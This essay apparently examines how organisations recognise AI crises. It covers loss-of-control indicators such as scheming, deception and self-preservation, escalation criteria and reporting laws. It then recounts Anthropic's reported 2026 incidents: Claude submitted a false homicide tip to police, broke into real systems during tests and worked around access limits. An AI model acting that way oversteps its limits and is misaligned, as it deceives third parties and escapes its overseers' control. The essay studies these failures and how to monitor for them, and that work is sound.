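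People can learn what to look for from a list of warning signs. But the list is also a prediction of what the next crisis will look like, and people who learn it may overlook whatever it leaves out.

### Seven warning signs and six levels

The Institute for Security and Technology, which ran the April 2025 exercise on ambiguous intelligence about an AI laboratory, found that participants in its exercises had little idea what losing control of an AI system would involve. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, define loss of control as a state in which a system has strayed so far from its authorized limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the unwanted results. To watch for it, they borrow indications and warning, a method used by intelligence agencies. During the Cold War, American analysts used this method to anticipate missile launches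 and military build-ups, deciding in advance which developments would suggest an attack and then looking for them.

In this method, an indicator is a theoretical behaviour that would suggest a loss of control is approaching, and an indication is a documented case of that behaviour in a laboratory or a deployed system. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators.

| Indicator | What the AI system does |
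|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursues goals its operators did not intend while appearing to cooperate |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable users or weakly supervised settings |
| Deception | Systematically creates false beliefs in people |
| Self-preservation | Tries to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement |
| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Obtains access, permissions, data or human help beyond its limits |
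| Goal misgeneralization | Pursues a goal that gave good results in training but causes harm in new situations |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becomes less truthful or less compliant with safety rules |

The night technician at the software company could use this list. Its signs of unauthorized resource acquisition include unusual requests for permissions and unexpected network connections, and an account that nobody asked for is similar. The eleven minutes missing from the log might mean that the agent was concealing an error, which the list counts as self-preservation. But the account and the gap might also be bugs. They become indications only when somebody confirms that the agent did what the indicator describes. Recognition is this step from indicator to indication, and the framework does not explain how to do it from incomplete signs.

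People are also likely to skip this step. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Tkeshelashvili said that some of these behaviours already appear in working products, where people often dismiss them as "glitches".

The team also proposes warning levels, partly modelled on Britain's terrorism threat levels.

| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
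| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments, or two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections do not work, and harm is occurring at scale |

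The levels are difficult to apply to a single event. If the technician is right about both signs, that night's events are an isolated incident, which is Level 2, but they also show two indicators in the same system, which is Level 3. The scale seems better suited to describing the state of AI as a whole, though Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't say which level currently applies. They write that all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments, academic research and deployed systems, which rules out Levels 0 and 1 by their definitions.

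If someone did maintain the scale, it could help an organization most by giving it a better idea of the base rate. Suppose experts raise the level, and staff can infer that 2% of ambiguous reports are now real crises, up from 0.5%. About 25% of the alarms from the team in the earlier example would then be real, up from 7%, so a manager would have good reason to respond faster to the same phone call. For this to work, someone would have to attach rough probabilities to the levels.

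Verma said in the same interview that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening. Reversibility matters a great deal in deciding how strongly to respond, but early signs rarely reveal it, because a company may not discover that it can't shut an agent off until it tries. The team also warns that systems may already be in use at scale by Level 4, and that they may act faster than people can respond. So the most important decisions should probably be made at Levels 2 and 3. The scale doesn't yet assign specific actions to any level, whereas an alarm plan with graded phases would.

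### Eight questions about an incident

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) covers the stage after someone has detected an incident. Its criteria help officials decide whether other countries need to get involved. The assessor works through a flowchart that ends in one of three results. "Escalate" means mobilizing an international response, "alert" means sharing information or offering help, and "discard" means that no international action is needed.

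1. Was AI a causal factor? If not, discard.
2. Is the system in scope? The framework excludes no field, so every incident continues.
3. Does an immediate trigger apply? There are three: an AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make up the trained model) and nobody has confirmed containment; or the developer can't confirm that it is able to correct the system or shut it down. Any of these means escalate.
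4. Is the incident part of a pattern? If it shares a root cause with a recent incident, assess them together.
5. Has it caused harm in a recognized category, and has that harm reached Level 4 or 5 on a five-level severity scale? If so, escalate.
6. Has it harmed more than one country, or is it spreading across borders in a way that requires action abroad or can't be undone? If so, escalate. If it is spreading across borders but neither condition holds, alert.
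7. Has it caused irreversible harm with consequences for other countries? If so, escalate.
8. Was it a near miss that would have been severe, and could the same failure happen in other developers' systems or in other countries? If so, alert. Otherwise, discard.

The triggers in the third question do not require any harm. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer may know about the theft within hours but cannot see what the thieves do next. By the time harm was confirmed, it would be too late to contain the model. Similarly, the International Health Regulations require countries to notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox, and of a few other diseases, regardless of how severe the outbreak looks.

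Question 4 is the most promising for crises that build in steps. The time limit is about 30 days for incidents with a shared technical cause, 60 for those that arise from similar uses or affect similar people, and 90 for similar behaviour in different models. An assessor who had to judge a month of the agent's unrequested accounts together would be more likely to ask why it keeps creating them. A 30-day limit would also have linked all of Traintown's fires and attempted fires, because the longest gap between them was 28 days, but a gap a few days longer would have split them into separate groups. Gomez and colleagues noticed this weakness when they tested a Russian influence campaign that lasted from 2024 to 2026, and they have no rule yet for reopening an expired group when new evidence turns up.

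### A spying campaign and an alleged poison plot

Gomez and colleagues tried the questions on ten incidents. They escalated five, classed two as alerts and discarded three.

One of the five was a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. State-sponsored hackers from a group linked to China had used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, against critical infrastructure in several countries. The incident passed the first question because AI was clearly a cause, and nothing excluded it at the second. None of the immediate triggers applied, because the hackers had not sought weapons or taken the model's weights, and Anthropic kept control of its system throughout. The assessors found no earlier incidents to group it with. They rated the harm to infrastructure and privacy at Level 4, which was enough to escalate.

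That rating depended heavily on one source, Anthropic, which had built the tool, detected the campaign, investigated it and published the findings. Outside researchers could not verify its main claims. But even with a lower rating of Level 3, the incident would have escalated at question 6, because it had harmed more than one country. The framework handles this kind of uncertainty well, provided that the company discloses the incident.

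The other incident was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which Indian authorities disrupted in November 2025. They seized chemicals and found evidence that someone had scouted possible targets. The accused was a doctor who already had a basic knowledge of toxicology. Gomez and colleagues discarded the case at the first question because no public evidence showed that the doctor had used AI.

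If investigators had confirmed that a chatbot gave the accused expert help in making ricin, the case would have passed the first question and met an immediate trigger at the third, changing the result from no action to the strongest action available. His ChatGPT history would settle whether he got such help. Indian investigators and OpenAI would have that history, but Gomez and colleagues think the investigators are unlikely to share it.

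Discarding the case also looks like a mistake under the framework's own rules. When assessors have little confidence about whether AI played a part, they are supposed to keep the incident provisionally while they look for more evidence. Here nobody knew whether AI was involved, and the team treated the case as if it wasn't. The team does ask whether the framework needs a "hold for investigation" status for suspected weapons cases. Adding one would create little extra work, since holding a case only requires asking for the records.

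The team also discarded a case in which OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's violent conversations, and the company allegedly did not alert the authorities before that user carried out a school shooting in British Columbia. They discarded it because AI had been a possible means of detecting the danger, not a cause of the harm. That may be a sensible limit for an international body, but recognizing a crisis also involves passing the judgement to someone who can act. A company that adopted these questions for its own use would need to add one about warnings it had received.

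The ten cases can't show how accurate the framework is, because there are no agreed right answers from which to calculate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. They would still make good material for a recognition drill, because they vary a lot and some of them lead to no action. Trainers could give each group the facts in the order they emerged and record when the group chose to escalate. They could hold back the chat history in the ricin case and see who asks for it.

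### What companies must report, and when

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, already requires their developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the normal deadline as 15 days after discovery, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives it as 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, but does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

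Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act covers "serious incidents" involving AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026). The deadlines below come from the text the EU adopted in 2024.

| | What triggers a report | Deadline | In force in early December 2026 |
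|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; a catastrophe; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, under a law that legislators amended to align with California's | 72 hours | No |
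| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, 10 after a death, or 2 for critical infrastructure | Yes, since August 2026 |

Most of these triggers require harm. In California, a catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Suppose a developer finds it can no longer shut down one of its models, but nobody has been hurt. Gomez and colleagues would have the developer escalate at once. SB 53 would require a report only after the loss of control had injured or killed someone, unless the model had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes. The European trigger for fundamental rights doesn't require physical damage, but an engineer can hardly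 judge during an incident whether somebody has infringed "obligations under Union law".

The deadlines also start late. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes a version of the RAISE Act that predates its final amendments. Under that version, developers had to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. If a technician noticed something on 1 June and her managers took until 20 June to decide that it was a critical safety incident, a report on 23 June would be on time. California's 15 days run from "discovery", which leaves room for a similar delay. These laws don't limit how long a company may take to recognize an incident, and they give it no reason to look harder.

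The 7-1-7 target for outbreaks also covers this earlier stage. A law for AI incidents could do something similar by requiring companies to report the date of the first sign. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists what a New York report must contain: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The date of the incident and the date somebody noticed it can be weeks apart.

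A company that must explain why an event qualifies may also choose not to report events it is unsure about. This could change, because the amended act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

None of the American duties would apply to the software company, which uses an AI agent but does not develop frontier models. Both states also plan for reports from the public, so the technician could report the agent herself if she knew the form existed.

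Mengesha and colleagues raise a different problem, which applies to every reporting duty. A prompt report achieves little unless the office receiving it can work out who is responsible, contain the problem and repair the damage.

### Planning for many crises without choosing one

Mengesha and colleagues criticize "predict-then-act" planning, in which officials rank risks by likelihood and impact and then prepare for the highest-ranked ones. They argue that this does not work for AI because experts' timelines differ by orders of magnitude and new abilities can emerge abruptly. Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, or that officials expect to occur less than once in 100,000 years. A new kind of AI crisis could easily fall outside both limits.

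Their main historical example is British planning for influenza. Some of that preparation also helped with Covid-19, so their claim that planning for influenza made the response ineffective is too strong.

They are also wary of thresholds, because people can disagree about where a threshold lies or whether events have crossed it, and use the disagreement as a reason to wait.

The team asks what a government would need if a given crisis happened today, rather than which crisis is likely. For example, it asks who would detect the crisis, which agency would be in charge, and whether that agency would have the legal power to act. Officials can answer these questions without agreeing on any probabilities, but the answers depend on which crises they consider. The US government once derived a list of the capabilities it needed from 15 National Planning Scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism.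 A capability that helped only against terrorism would have been useful in 80% of those scenarios, while one that helped in every other kind of disaster would have been useful in only 20%. The choice of scenarios had the same effect as assuming that terrorism was four times as likely as everything else, even though nobody had to make that claim.

To limit this kind of bias, Mengesha and colleagues state in advance how their scenarios will differ. They vary each of four classes of crisis along three axes, and each axis has two values.

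| Class | Axes |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is access to the AI concentrated or widespread? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does anyone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorized to use AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does anyone intend the outcome? Is the actor authorized? Is access concentrated? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Does anyone intend the outcome? Is access concentrated? Does the AI act without human approval? |

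Three axes with two values each give eight combinations for each class, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one. The FlowGPT exercise would cover one combination at the start and another after the release of the open-weight model. A planner who wrote scenarios from memory might well produce several deliberate attacks and no accidents, a gap that is easy to see when the scenarios are sorted by the axes.

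The planners next define capabilities as pairs of an action and a target, such as containing an AI system's deployment. They list 65. For each scenario, raters go through these steps:

1. Decide whether the scenario creates a need for the capability. If it doesn't, stop.
2. Rate how effective the capability would be, on a three-point scale from negligible to major.
3. Decide whether it is necessary, meaning that the response would fail without it and nothing could replace it.
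4. Rate the harm that using it would do, again on three points.
5. Decide whether a competent government could improvise it in time, or would have to prepare it beforehand.

A government then picks a rule for choosing among the capabilities. Under the "no-regret" rule, a capability scores a point for every scenario in which it is needed, at least partly effective and not severely harmful. A stricter rule counts only the scenarios in which the capability would change the course of the crisis. In the pilot, activating institutions and joint international action ranked highest under most rules. But under the stricter rule, activating institutions qualified in only 4% of the 28 scenarios (about one), while containing deployed AI systems qualified in 32% (about nine).

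This is scenario planning in which no single scenario decides the result. If one of the 28 turns out to be absurd, removing it changes a capability's score by at most a few percentage points, whereas an exercise built around one absurd scenario would waste the participants' time. The team doesn't weight the scenarios by likelihood, so nobody has to settle whether a pandemic or a cyberattack is more probable. They acknowledge that this isn't neutral, because the mix of scenarios then acts as the weighting.

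The rankings deserve little trust so far. The team's own members did the rating, and they covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. A full matrix would take 65 × 28 = 1,820 assessments from each rater, and every assessment has several parts. Mengesha and colleagues say they consider the results tentative and offer them as an illustration.

The raters judged that some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had an independent 90% chance of possessing each one, it would have all 12 only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). The raters also judged that governments could improvise less in a loss of control than in a biological or cyber crisis. If a larger study confirms these ratings, a country that prepared only the most popular capabilities might still be unable to respond.

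Mengesha and colleagues' method includes no triggers for action, which they describe as both a deliberate choice and a real limit. Their rating procedure also leaves out the problem of recognizing a crisis. To decide when a capability would come into use, raters look for the earliest moment at which a well-meaning government would know it was needed and agree to use it. This assumption excludes delays like the three days between Traintown's second fire and its full alarm.

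### What a list leaves out

A fixed list does more harm when fewer future crises resemble the ones on it. Suppose a team without a list recognizes 60% of all crises. After studying a list, it recognizes 90% of the listed kinds but only 40% of the others, because its members have stopped looking for anything else. If four in five crises are of a listed kind, the team now recognizes 80% overall. If two in five are, it still recognizes 60%, and if fewer are, it does worse than it did without the list. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI, but there is some evidence of the effect. Students who practised finding one letter in experiments by Becker and colleagues did not get better at finding another, and Denver Health's alert for fever and rash did not go off for an infant who had only the rash.

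The seven indicators of loss of control all describe what the AI system does, so they miss cases where people stop supervising it in any meaningful way. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call this passive loss of control, as distinct from active, and credit the distinction to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A manager who approves 300 of an agent's requests a day without reading them would set off none of the indicators. The team also acknowledges that "unknown unknowns" dominate the risk of losing control and that future systems may escape control in ways nobody has foreseen.

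The escalation criteria are less exposed to this problem, because most of the questions concern an incident's consequences. An assessor can ask whether harm is spreading or irreversible without having foreseen its cause. The severity scale is narrower, because it mainly measures tangible damage and makes no allowance for child victims. In January 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok created and shared sexualized images of real people, including children, without their consent. Under this scale, Gomez and colleagues could rate the harm no higher than Level 3. They still escalated the incident under question 6, but only once the harm was widespread and regulators in 12 jurisdictions had opened investigations.

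They found this flaw by working through a specific case, as South Korea's specialists had when they found that a coronavirus test was missing. Scenarios are therefore useful for checking a list as well as practising with it.

Capabilities depend less on predicting the crisis than warning signs do. A government can use a lead agency and a contact at each AI company even in a crisis that no planner imagined. But for the pilot's library, Mengesha and colleagues chose crises with clear trigger events or tangible harms where possible, because it is easier to say when these begin. The library therefore leaves out many of the gradual crises that people find hardest to recognize, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect a loss of control to be gradual.

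People without a written list of warning signs still make predictions, and they base them on whatever they heard last. Lieutenant Tyler had no such list at Pearl Harbor, so he interpreted the radar report in light of a friend's remark.

A list can also help people notice what is not on it, as South Korea's laboratory procedure did for unknown diseases. The software company could add an eighth category to the seven indicators, for anything the agent does that nobody can explain. Staff would escalate those cases like any others, and managers would count them separately. If a year passed with no reports in that category, managers should suspect that staff had stopped reporting whatever did not fit the seven indicators.

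## Anthropic's late discovery of unintended model actions in 2026

Late on 18 July 2026, an AI model that Anthropic was testing sent a made-up witness statement to a Philadelphia police website. Both Anthropic's test logs and the website's records contained the message from that night on, but nobody noticed it for more than two months.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes this and other actions that the company's model, Claude, took on real systems during tests and everyday internal use. Claude submitted sensitive forms it should not have sent, exploited a software flaw on a server, reached data that the owners had restricted or charged for, and got around limits on its own tool for reading web pages. Anthropic did not name the organizations involved, partly at their request, so outsiders can check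 little of this apart from the Philadelphia case, which the police confirmed.

### The false tip

The model was Claude Haiku 4.5. Its job was to visit randomly chosen web pages, think of a task somebody might do on each, and do it. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip and part of Claude's instructions. The testers had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. Claude wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, though the page contained no description.

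The website's notification email went to spam, and Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October, CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports. Officers then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

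The tip therefore went unnoticed for 72 days, and the police heard about it nine days after it was discovered. The 7-1-7 target for outbreaks allows seven days for the first step and one day for the second. A false tip is much less urgent than an outbreak, but the comparison shows that most of the delay came before anyone noticed the tip. The discovery date comes from a small news site, though the total of 81 days does not depend on it.

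The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Police officials also met with Anthropic representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

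Anthropic says that the cases it has found so far had "minimal real-world impact". This seems right for the Philadelphia case, since no detective spent any time on the tip. But the company was lucky that a spam filter it didn't control stopped the email. If the email had gotten through, someone might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist.

The false tip was more like a near miss than a crisis, but it matters because Anthropic could have overlooked something worse in the same way. It is also a good example of an ambiguous sign. The American agencies' definition of a control incident requires an agent to break its operator's limits. Anthropic had set no limit on forms, so a technician applying that definition would have had to argue that a false witness statement is "destructive", and could reasonably have closed the case instead.

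### Four break-ins found months later

Anthropic had already made several late discoveries that year. In some cybersecurity tests, the company asked Claude to break into a fictional computer and retrieve a secret. The instructions said that the test was a simulation without internet access. According to Virtualization Review (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm it ran the tests with, had left the tests connected to the internet. Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems.

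Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on 23 July and identified three such incidents the next day. The earliest of the three dated from April. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company searched for them. Anthropic had about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did in each test) and wanted to publish quickly, so it relied on an AI agent to search them. The agent missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident among them, from January.

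The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

| | When it happened | When Anthropic noticed | When outsiders learned of it | Time unnoticed |
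|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest of the first three break-ins | April | 24 July | By 30 July | 12 to 16 weeks |
| Fourth break-in | January | August | By 9 September | 26 to 35 weeks |
| False tip | 18 July | 28 September | Police on 7 October, the public on 9 October | 10 weeks |

Anthropic had the evidence all along, but most of the delay came before anyone decided to look. After it stopped the tests and started looking, it found the first three break-ins in a day.

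### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, described a new classifier, a program that sorts events into types. It watches for models that aggressively probe a test environment, try to escape from it or unexpectedly obtain internet access. If it detects this, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The alert is automatic, whereas officers at Pearl Harbor had to relay the news by telephone.

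But this classifier would probably not have stopped the false tip, because Claude was supposed to be on the internet that night and wasn't trying to escape. Anthropic had built the classifier to detect the kind of incident it had just discovered, much as Denver Health's alert looked for measles patients with both a fever and a rash.

Anthropic made broader changes in October. It turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This leaves a gap because some of the actions happened in internal use rather than in evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Anthropic is also changing how it trains Claude. It blames most of the incidents on what it calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction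 instead of stopping.

Anthropic thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by stating clearly which sites and actions each task allowed, according to a Korean summary of its report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). But customers give Claude ambiguous tasks every day, so the company does not want to rely on instructions alone.

### Rehearsing the day after

On the day Anthropic published its October report, Curi reported in Axios that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what would follow an AI catastrophe. They expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. The cause might be a swarm of AI agents that escapes from a company's test environment, or a criminal who finds an unexpected use for an available model. Many industry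 insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

The decisions they practise are largely political. The planners want to know how to respond when the public and politicians turn against AI companies. They assume that Democrats would try to shut AI down quickly but would struggle, because the economy depends heavily on AI investment and anyone can already download capable models. Curi writes that the planning is mainly about educating members of Congress, so that the companies can influence the laws that follow a catastrophe.

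Curi does not mention any practice in detecting the event, though that doesn't prove that the companies neglect detection. An OpenAI spokesperson said that its teams work through "a range of potential scenarios", and Anthropic declined to comment. But in the scenario Axios describes, the power is already off, which people would notice without training. If a swarm of agents from a company's own tests caused the outage, it would have been more useful to notice them earlier, when the only evidence was a few odd lines in a log.

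### An old script

In *The Day After 2*, an essay for his newsletter on AI, Sean Lawson (2026) argues that the companies are repeating a script that American cybersecurity policy has followed for thirty years. In this script, a catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards, unless fear of the scenario persuades it to act sooner. Journalists then treat serious people's worry as evidence of the danger.

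Lawson traces the name to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. RAND turned the idea into a planning method in the early 1990s. In the scenario of a RAND study published in 1996, Iran launches devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Lawson points out that the United States is now at war with Iran, and that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

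One scenario that turned out differently does not discredit the method, because scenario writers don't necessarily claim their scenarios are likely. Lawson makes a stronger point about motives. He compares the exercises to corporate research that doubles as marketing, and identifies Congress as the audience. Curi's account supports him. A company that rehearses how to talk to Congress after a blackout is practising how to protect itself, which won't necessarily help restore power.

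Lawson also warns that appeals to fear often backfire. Officials who have heard about a coming cyber catastrophe since the 1990s may dismiss a real warning, as Admiral Bloch did at Pearl Harbor.

Lawson still wants companies to plan. He agrees with Eisenhower that plans are useless but planning is indispensable, and notes that political scientists have made war games more systematic. There is a good case for some day-after rehearsals, because lawmakers would choose measures in a hurry after a catastrophe, and some might not work. For example, some members of both parties support requiring a "kill switch" for advanced AI, but experts doubt that anyone could turn off all AI systems. A rehearsal with engineers in the room could expose this problem in an afternoon, as the 1905 war game revealed that Britain had too few ships.

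The incidents of 2026 were very different from the companies' scenario. Besides the false tip and the break-ins, Curi mentions a hacker from China who allegedly used AI tools to steal data from tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. None of these cut off anyone's power. An organization that practises only for a blackout may not think to look for a theft or a false message.

### A sample recognition drill

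Organizations can turn the false tip into a short recognition drill. The version below is an untested illustration with invented log entries. Like the Army's vignettes, it stops before anyone chooses a full response.

The players work for a company that tests AI agents. Each gets a list of 60 one-line log entries, most of them routine, and may open up to five full transcripts. At any point a player can escalate an entry to the head of security, who can stop the tests. The signs of the real incident arrive in this order:

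| Inject | Date in the story | What the players receive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before 18 July | The agent's instructions, which forbid logging in, buying things and "anything destructive" but do not mention forms |
| 2 | 18 July | A log entry: "Task completed. One form submitted. Site owner: police department." |
| 3 | 18 July, only for players who open the transcript | The text of the form, in which the agent poses as a witness |
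| 4 | 24 July | News that agents in three other tests broke into real systems |
| 5 | 15 August | News that the search for such cases missed some transcripts |

The list also contains two harmless cases that look similar. In one, an agent appears to have submitted a complaint to a city's parks department, but the transcript shows that the website was a copy on the company's own server. In the other, an agent in a cybersecurity test connected to the internet, but a manager had approved the connection and the agent only read a public weather page. The players do not know how many of the cases are real.

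Each player receives two scores. The first is the time to escalation, counted in days of the story from 18 July. A player who never escalates the real case gets 72 days, the time Anthropic took. The second is the number of harmless cases she escalates. Opening a transcript does not count as a false alarm. Four imaginary players show why both scores are necessary:

| What the player does | Days to escalation | False alarms |
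|---|---|---|
| Escalates all three odd entries at once | 0 | 2 of 2 |
| Opens the three transcripts, then escalates one | 0 | 0 of 2 |
| Waits for the news on 24 July, then escalates the false tip and the internet connection | 6 | 1 of 2 |
| Never escalates anything | 72 | 0 of 2 |

The first player would look as good as the second if the trainers measured only speed, and so would the fourth if they measured only false alarms.

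A player may notice at inject 1 that the instructions allow forms. This deserves credit as a prediction, because nothing has happened yet. At inject 3, someone should pause that test and phone the police department, but there is no need to wake the whole company.

One round gives little information about an individual player, because with two harmless cases her false-alarm rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Twenty players would provide 40 judgements of harmless cases, which is enough to roughly estimate the group's rate. Trainers should also change the details, since anyone who followed the news in October 2026 would recognize the police form. A false complaint to a hospital would work just as well.

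### Training people or monitoring automatically

The drill gives players a short list and a reason to read it, and Anthropic's staff had neither. At five minutes per transcript, one person working full-time would need six or seven years to read 141,000 of them and more than 20,000 years to read 481 million. Lieutenant Tyler misjudged a report he received by telephone, but there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic or the police department read the false tip before 28 September. Training more people to interpret such messages would have made no difference while the message stayed in a log and a spam folder.

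Automatic monitoring therefore mattered more. A simple rule that held every form addressed to a government website until a person approved it would have stopped the tip. It would also have interrupted many harmless tests, but that is a minor drawback when a test sends an AI model to random websites.

Still, people have to decide what a monitor looks for. Anthropic was already running very large automated searches in the weeks before it found the tip. If the tip's transcript was among the 481 million, the first scan should have picked it out because it contained a web address. But millions of other transcripts also contained one, and a reviewer looking for cases as serious as the break-ins could have passed over a form.

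Staff had their best chance to shorten the delay on 24 July, six days after the tip, when Anthropic had just learned that tests had affected real systems. The Army's researchers recommended moderately general habits, and one such habit would be to ask at that point which other tests could do the same. The list would have included the test on random web pages. If staff had searched those transcripts within a week, they would have found the tip by 31 July, about eight weeks earlier than they did. This is easier to see in hindsight. In late July they were dealing with break-ins, which were more serious, and had no particular reason to worry about forms.

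The people most worth training are therefore the few who design the tests and choose what the monitors search for, and those who receive the alerts. If a monitor reviews 9.2 million transcripts and wrongly flags only one in every 10,000 harmless ones, the people receiving its alerts have to sort through about 920 false alarms to find a handful of real incidents. A recognition drill could prepare them for this work.

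Training might also have shortened the nine days between finding the tip and telling the police, though a written rule about whom to call might have worked as well. The new state reporting laws would probably not have made the company act faster, because most of their reporting requirements apply only when harm has occurred.

Anthropic could give its monitors the same drill by planting invented incidents among real transcripts and counting how many the monitors find. Even if they found all 60 of 60, they might still be missing up to about 5% of such cases, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. The company would also need to plant harmless look-alikes to count false alarms.
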